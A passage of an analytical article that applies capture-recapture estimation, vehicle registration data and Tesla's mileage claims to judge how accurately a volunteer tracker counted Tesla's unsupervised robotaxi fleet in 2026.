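The method also needs enough repeat sightings, at least seven according to McNair and colleagues. They calculate that for a population of 100 fish, Chapman's formula underestimates the population by about 30% on average if each sample catches 10 fish, but by only about 1% if each catches 20. With 40 unsupervised cars in Texas and half of them recorded each week, two consecutive weeks would have about 10 cars in common, which is enough. In the Bay Area, two weekly samples of 9 cars from a fleet of 113 would have less than one car in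 common on average.

#### What data would it take?

Estimating how many cars a week of logged rides misses would require a list of plates for each of two consecutive weeks, with the city of each ride and whether a Tesla employee was aboard. Much of this should be in Robotaxi Tracker's database, since every approved ride has a plate, a date and a service area, according to its methodology.

The site's summary of each car, which includes the dates of the first and latest sightings and the total number of trips, would not be enough. A car first seen on 1 April and last seen on 26 May may or may not have been recorded in the first week of May. The trip totals would still give a rough warning, because many cars with just one trip each would suggest that many more had none.

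Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for May, although a forum poster was able to count plates in the open ride log.

### Where the assumptions fail

*Estimating regional prevalence of chronic hepatitis C with a capture-recapture analysis* lists four assumptions behind the method: nobody joins or leaves the population, everyone has the same chance of being caught in the second sample, being caught once doesn't change the chance of being caught again, and the two samples are independent. Tesla's fleet and the tracker's volunteers probably break all four, and some of the errors raise the estimate while others lower it.

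#### Some cars work more than others

Unequal use makes the estimate too low, because the same busy cars turn up in both weeks. In a hypothetical fleet of 40 cars, 20 are busy and each have an 80% chance of being recorded in a week, while the other 20 each have a 20% chance. Volunteers would record about 20 cars each week, 13 or 14 of them in both weeks, and Chapman's formula would give about 29 cars instead of 40.

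Over 30 days, volunteers would record about 32 cars from that invented fleet. The weekly and monthly counts of 20 and 32 almost match the real late-May figures of 20 and 33. A fleet of 40 cars with uneven workloads therefore fits the evidence about as well as the simple model's fleet of 34 equally busy cars.

McKanna described repeated rides in the same car to Electrek, which is some evidence that Austin's cars are used unevenly. If a regular rider takes five trips in one car, the tracker records five rides but only one car. Dividing rides by cars then makes the week's coverage look more complete than it was.

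#### Volunteers go to the same places

Arazy, Kaplan-Mintz and colleagues (2024) spent four years with volunteers in northern Israel who report wildlife on the iNaturalist website. *A local community on a global collective intelligence platform* describes how such reports cluster near people's homes and regular routes, and during waking hours. About 400 people contributed to the project, but 27 made 82% of the records.

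If Robotaxi Tracker relied on a similarly small core of contributors, a city's weekly count could drop noticeably when one active rider went on holiday. A car that worked mostly late at night, or in a suburb where no regular contributor lived, could go unrecorded in both weeks, and the estimate would again be too low.

Gupta, Joshi and Vidya (2017), in *Effects of social organization, trap arrangement and density, sampling scale*, tested three capture-recapture models on simulated Asian elephants that moved alone or in groups. Most estimates were too low, some by almost the entire population. Trap placement explained more of the error than grouping did. Location matters for robotaxi counts too, because volunteers may record several cars from one area and none from elsewhere.

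#### Riders photograph new cars first

Volunteers' preference for new cars lowers the weekly count and reduces the overlap between weeks, so a capture-recapture estimate comes out too high. *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* describes the same problem with people who took part in a first survey and avoided the second. Automatic logging should reduce this bias.

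People can also lose interest in reporting. Arazy and colleagues note that reports of a species may fall because there are fewer animals or because people have stopped reporting them now that they seem so common. They consider it nearly impossible to tell which from the reports alone.

#### Cars join and leave

If cars leave between the two weeks and others replace them, the estimate is too high. Suppose Tesla has 30 cars in service, then withdraws six and adds six new ones. For this case, McNair and colleagues give a formula that assumes large samples. It produces an estimate of about 38, although there were never more than 30 cars in service at once. If Tesla only adds cars, the method roughly estimates the later, larger fleet.

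If Tesla draws a different set of cars from a large pool each week, capture-recapture estimates the size of the pool rather than the number of cars in service that week. In the Bay Area, where Tesla had registered far more cars than drivers, the two could be very different.

A more complex model that allows for arrivals and departures may not help. *Use of Capture-recapture Techniques to Estimate Public Use* reports that one such model failed because vehicles left the wildlife area and then came back, but that Chapman's simpler formula gave acceptable figures for each sample day. Tesla's cars also come and go, so two consecutive weeks in late May, when the cumulative count had almost stopped rising, would have been a better test than one week in April and one in May.

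Another option would be to compare two samples from the same week, logged rides and street photographs. That would leave less time for cars to join or leave the fleet. But volunteers in both groups are more likely to meet a busy car than an idle one, so the estimate would probably still be too low.

### Errors that make the count too high

If a volunteer misreads a plate and the administrator doesn't notice, the tracker can gain a car that doesn't exist. Johansson, Samelius and colleagues (2020) call such additions "ghosts" in *Identification errors in camera-trap studies result in systematic population overestimation*. They asked eight people to tell 16 captive snow leopards apart by their spots, using photographs from 40 occasions. The observers got 12.5% of the occasions wrong, mostly by splitting one animal into two, and this inflated the population estimates by about a third on average.

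A plate is easier to read than a leopard's spots, and administrators review each new car, so the tracker's error rate is probably much lower. A rider who picks the wrong plate when logging a trip credits the ride to the wrong car but doesn't add a new car to the list. But even one error can matter in a small sample. In the earlier example, with 12 cars logged in both weeks, misreading one of those plates in the second week would raise the estimate from 28 to about 30.

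Retired cars could inflate a cumulative count by as many as 56, the number of inactive vehicles CleanTechnica found on the tracker's Austin page. A retired car can also stay in the 30-day count for up to a month after its last ride and in the seven-day count for up to a week, or longer if a rider logs an old trip without a date.

Outdated labels mostly make the unsupervised count too low, but wrong labels could also make it too high. Someone glancing only at the driver's side could miss a monitor in the passenger seat and mistake a supervised car for an unsupervised one. Tesla could also put a monitor back into a car the tracker had already labelled unsupervised.

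Inexperienced volunteers may be especially likely to make the first of these mistakes. *Citizen surveillance for environmental monitoring* notes that novices tend to over-report rare species that are easy to spot, and a Tesla with nobody in the front was both rare and easy to spot in May. The paper also notes that gradual changes in observer quality can distort apparent population trends. An influx of new users could therefore have raised the unsupervised count even if Tesla removed no monitors.

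## What did later events show about the tracker's accuracy?

Later events showed that Robotaxi Tracker's active counts could be far too low. In August 2026 the site showed 28 unsupervised cars in six markets, and a week later McKanna reported about 84 in three cities. The May count of 20 was probably much more accurate, and the site's cumulative counts proved more reliable than its active ones. Tesla has since registered so many more cars that the May figures can't be used to estimate its present fleet.

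### The August revision

The counts stayed low for most of the summer. In June, Electrek reported that people had recorded 31 Teslas in seven days across all markets, 14 of them unsupervised. In mid-August the site showed 28 active unsupervised cars in six markets in Texas and Florida.

Around 20 August, McKanna gave a reporter very different numbers. Riders had logged 170 trips in 54 different cars in Austin over the previous two weeks, all without a Tesla employee aboard, according to The Verge's *Tesla Robotaxis appear to go fully unsupervised in Austin*. Roughly 30 more driverless Teslas had been running in Dallas and Houston over the previous week. The Next Web reported that McKanna attributed the difference to lags in some of the site's metrics and to revised sources that had turned up more unsupervised cars.

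The 54 cars were counted over two weeks and the 28 possibly over only one, but the longer period explains little of the difference. If every car was equally likely to appear in a ride log, 170 trips in 54 cars imply an Austin fleet of about 57, and one week of logs would have included about 44 of them. Adding the 30 in Dallas and Houston gives about 74 cars in one week in three cities, still far more than 28 in six markets.

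Tesla was also removing monitors that summer, so some of the increase was real. But most of it came from better data, because the 170 trips went back two weeks, to days when the site still showed 28.

The list of known plates seems to have been more up to date. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) included an X post of 18 August in which a rider described a new Austin plate as "the 94th unsupervised one". At least one person therefore had a tally of 94 unsupervised plates at about the time the site showed 28 active cars, though it is unclear whether the 94 covered Austin alone.

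The older figures continued to appear after the correction. The Next Web's article on the 54 cars also repeated a report that the Austin fleet had shrunk from about 25 in the spring to around 17. The 25 appears to be the cumulative count from 30 April, which also covered Dallas and Houston.

### Could the same lag have affected May?

The May count could have had the same fault, but there are limits to how many cars it could have missed.

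One problem in August was that some cars the tracker listed as supervised were giving unsupervised rides. In the week to 26 May, outdated labels could have made the tracker miss at most five unsupervised cars, because people recorded only about 25 Teslas in Texas that week and the site already listed 20 of them as unsupervised. Over 30 days, it could have missed about seven.

The tracker's supervised and unsupervised labels may have become outdated soon afterwards. Electrek's June figures included 16 active cars in Austin and 7 in Dallas. Only 14 cars across all markets were labelled unsupervised, so at least nine of those 23 were labelled supervised, compared with about five in all of Texas in late May. But Tesla had opened Dallas without monitors and had just extended unsupervised service to all of metropolitan Austin. Outdated labels are a more likely explanation than Tesla putting employees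 back into the cars, though this inference rests on one set of figures.

The tracker could have missed more cars because rides were never reported to its site than because its labels were out of date. If all 42 Teslas on the Texas register were carrying passengers, unreported rides could account for up to 22 missing cars.

As a share of the register, the tracker's May count looks more like its corrected August data than its faulty August data. The register listed 476 Teslas on 22 September, 285 more than 30 days earlier, according to Lambert, which leaves 191 around 23 August. The faulty count of 28 was at most 15% of that total, and the revised figure of about 84 was 44%. In May, the seven-day count was 48% of the register. The comparison is only rough because companies have up to 30 days to report new cars and Tesla was adding them quickly in August.

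### The September surge and fall

Tesla held a launch event for the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September and invited supporters and influencers to ride in it. The tracker's seven-day count of cars seen carrying riders in the city rose past 100, then fell to 8 by 22 September.

Lambert took this to mean that very few cars were working. On this reading, the launch had briefly inflated the numbers, and the Austin fleet was back to about the size it had been when the service opened in June 2025. The low count was even more striking beside the register:

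| Tesla cars, 22 September 2026 | Area | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | Texas | 476 (409 Model Ys, 67 Cybercabs) |
| Registered and matched to a plate seen on the road, at any time | Texas | 265 |
| Registered and seen in the past 30 days | Texas | 179 |
| Seen carrying riders in the past 7 days | Austin | 8 |

Since the 8 covers only rides in Austin, it does not mean that only 8 of the 476 cars were in use.

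The 211 registered cars without a matching plate are also weak evidence that Tesla was leaving cars parked. Tesla had registered 285 of its cars in the previous 30 days, so all 211 could have been new arrivals. Volunteers were finding new cars fairly quickly. Only 191 of the registered cars were older, so at least 74 of the 265 matches were cars registered in those 30 days.

The obvious alternative to Lambert's reading is that fewer people were reporting rides. The influencers who had flown in for the launch were the kind of people who log their rides, and Lambert noted that ride videos dried up after they left. Their departure would have lowered the count even if Tesla had kept every car on the road.

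But their departure can't explain the whole drop. It should have returned reporting to its August level, before the event, and at that level a count of 8 would mean only about 10 cars were working in Austin. If all 57 cars estimated for August were still in service, riders must have been logging each one about a tenth as often as they did then. A fault in the automatic ride logging could have caused that, but this is a guess.

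The 30-day figure is inconclusive because its window includes the launch week. More than 100 of the 179 cars could have come from those few days alone.

### Do Tesla's miles fit the counts?

The tracker's counts can be checked against Tesla's mileage figures, which do not depend on volunteers. On 22 July, Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, told investors that the cars had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). On 3 September, the company put the total at 1 million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

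Both totals cover driving without a human supervisor in the car, so they should exclude the Bay Area. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) named six cities with unsupervised service: Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Tesla did not break down the miles by city. The totals probably include miles driven between rides, so they are not comparable with the paid miles in Tesla's quarterly updates.

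The cars drove 620,000 miles in the 43 days between the two announcements, or about 14,400 a day. The table divides that daily mileage by several possible fleet sizes and adds an estimate for late May. The last column assumes an average speed of 20 mph, which is a guess.

| Period in 2026 | Unsupervised miles per day, all cities | Cars sharing them | Miles per car per day | Hours at 20 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
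| 22 July to 3 September | 14,400 | 28 | 515 | 26 |
| 22 July to 3 September | 14,400 | 54 | 267 | 13 |
| 22 July to 3 September | 14,400 | 84 | 172 | 9 |
| 22 July to 3 September | 14,400 | 100 | 144 | 7 |
| Late May | About 2,400 | 20 | 120 | 6 |
| Late May | About 2,400 | 39 | 62 | 3 |

Twenty-eight cars could not have driven that far, because each would have needed about 26 hours a day, even without stopping for charging or cleaning. Fifty-four cars could have done it with heavy use, but that figure covered only Austin. With the 30 cars in Dallas and Houston included, the daily distance per car looks reasonable for a taxi. Tesla's mileage therefore supports McKanna's revision and suggests that the true fleet was at least as large as the revised count.

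#### The miles around May

Tesla published no unsupervised total for May, so the 2,400 miles a day is an estimate. The first 380,000 miles took 181 days, counting from the first unsupervised customer rides on 22 January, which is an average of 2,100 a day. Tesla also described its unsupervised mileage as growing at a double-digit weekly rate, according to James. If the total grew steadily at anywhere between 10% and 17% a week, the cars were driving about 2,400 miles a day in late May. (The upper rate is roughly what it takes to get from 380,000 to 1 million in six weeks.)

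Even if the cars drove all 380,000 miles after 7 May, when the cumulative count levelled off, they would have averaged 5,000 miles a day, or 250 for each of 20 cars. This upper limit is high for a taxi, but possible.

So the mileage rules out the August count but not the May one. Either 20 or 39 cars would have driven a believable distance each, so the mileage can't show which number was in use. It does make a large hidden fleet unlikely, because 200 cars covering 2,400 miles a day would have averaged 12 miles each.

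#### The miles in September

Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, has no obvious reason to exaggerate the mileage. That total leaves almost 1 million miles for the 27 days after the launch event, or up to 37,000 a day. This is about 200 miles a day for each of the 179 registered cars that people had seen in Texas, without allowing for cars in Florida.

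The launch period alone is unlikely to account for so many miles. If the driving had nearly stopped by 15 September, those 179 cars would have needed to average more than 400 miles a day until then. Tesla must have kept a good number of cars running later in the month, though not necessarily in Austin. IT之家 published figures from Tesla's first robotaxi safety report showing that Dallas accounted for 608,130 unsupervised miles by 18 October, second only to Austin.

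The count of 8 is therefore poor evidence about Tesla's whole fleet. In Austin, Tesla may have withdrawn most of its cars after the launch, but a gap in the tracker's data seems at least as likely, given how fast the company was registering new cars.

Crash reports are also consistent with the fleet driving much more in late summer than in spring. Motorhead counted three driverless Tesla crashes a month in federal data from May to July, then nine in August and six in September. These numbers are small, and crashes depend on luck as well as distance.

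#### The other tracker's million miles

Basenor, citing Robotaxi Safety Tracker, wrote that 96 unsupervised cars in Austin had driven 1,059,840 miles since their last incident as of 19 July. Three days later, Tesla reported a total of only 380,000 unsupervised miles across all cities since January.

The larger figure almost certainly came from a formula, because it is exactly 96 cars multiplied by 115 miles a day and by 96 days. The calculation seems to assume that every car on the list worked every day, which is the same mistake as reading a cumulative count as an active one. It also makes the cars look safer than the evidence allows by adding crash-free miles that they probably never drove.

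### How far has the fleet moved since May?

Tesla's entry on the Texas register grew from 42 cars in late May to about 314 on 1 September and 1,507 in mid-November. The May figure comes from Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026), the September figure from 车圈内参's *特斯拉将Cybercab纳入Robotaxi运营体系，登记45辆* (2026), and the November figure, which covers only Cybercabs, from Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026).

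| Date in 2026 | Registered Model Ys | Registered Cybercabs | Total registered in Texas | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 42 | 0 | 42 | Bloomberg |
| 1 September | About 269 | 45 | About 314 | 车圈内参 |
| 22 September | 409 | 67 | 476 | Lambert |
| 17 November | 734 | 773 | 1,507 | IT之家 |
| 26 November | Not given | 1,107 | Not given | Hale |

Tesla had about 1,840 registered cars in Texas by 26 November, assuming the number of Model Ys had not changed in the previous nine days. That was roughly 44 times as many as in May, when Waymo had nearly 14 times as many registered cars as Tesla. Tesla first overtook Waymo on 10 November, and Waymo had 1,321 registered cars on 17 November.

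Many of the new cars had not yet carried anyone. IT之家 described a video of more than 50 Cybercabs in a Dallas car park in mid-November, when the public could ride in one only in Austin. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Cybercabs were operating in both cities by 2 December and that Tesla planned to start in Miami on 10 December.

Robotaxi Tracker's count for Houston also grew. In late May the site had six unsupervised cars on record there and had counted three of them as active in the past week. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the site counted 34 driverless Model Ys in the city on 26 October, at least a fivefold rise on either measure, but did not state the time window.

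By 29 November riders had logged 518 Cybercabs, presumably also on Robotaxi Tracker. That was 47% of the 1,107 on the register. In May the cumulative count of unsupervised cars had been 93% of the register, so the tracker might seem to have become much less thorough.

Most of the difference comes from how recently Tesla had registered the cars. The register listed 573 Cybercabs from late October until 17 November. Tesla added the other 534 over the next nine days, including a record 285 on Thanksgiving, three days before Hale's article. Riders had logged 518 Cybercabs, equal to 90% of the 573 that had been registered for about a month. Some of the 518 may have been newer cars, so the share of older cars logged was probably somewhat lower. Even so, the cumulative count covered a far larger fleet about as well as it had in May, with a delay of a few weeks.

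Tesla's latest mileage claim is less useful as a check. On 2 December the company announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari noted that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving or tests before paid rides began. If it was all unsupervised, the cars had driven about 8 million miles in two months, or roughly 127,000 a day, but the daily figure could be much lower if the total included supervised miles.

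The 518 Cybercabs alone are 13 times the 39 unsupervised cars that people had recorded in Texas by the end of May. The number of cars working in a given week has probably also grown many times over, but there does not seem to be a statewide seven-day count for November to compare with May's 20.
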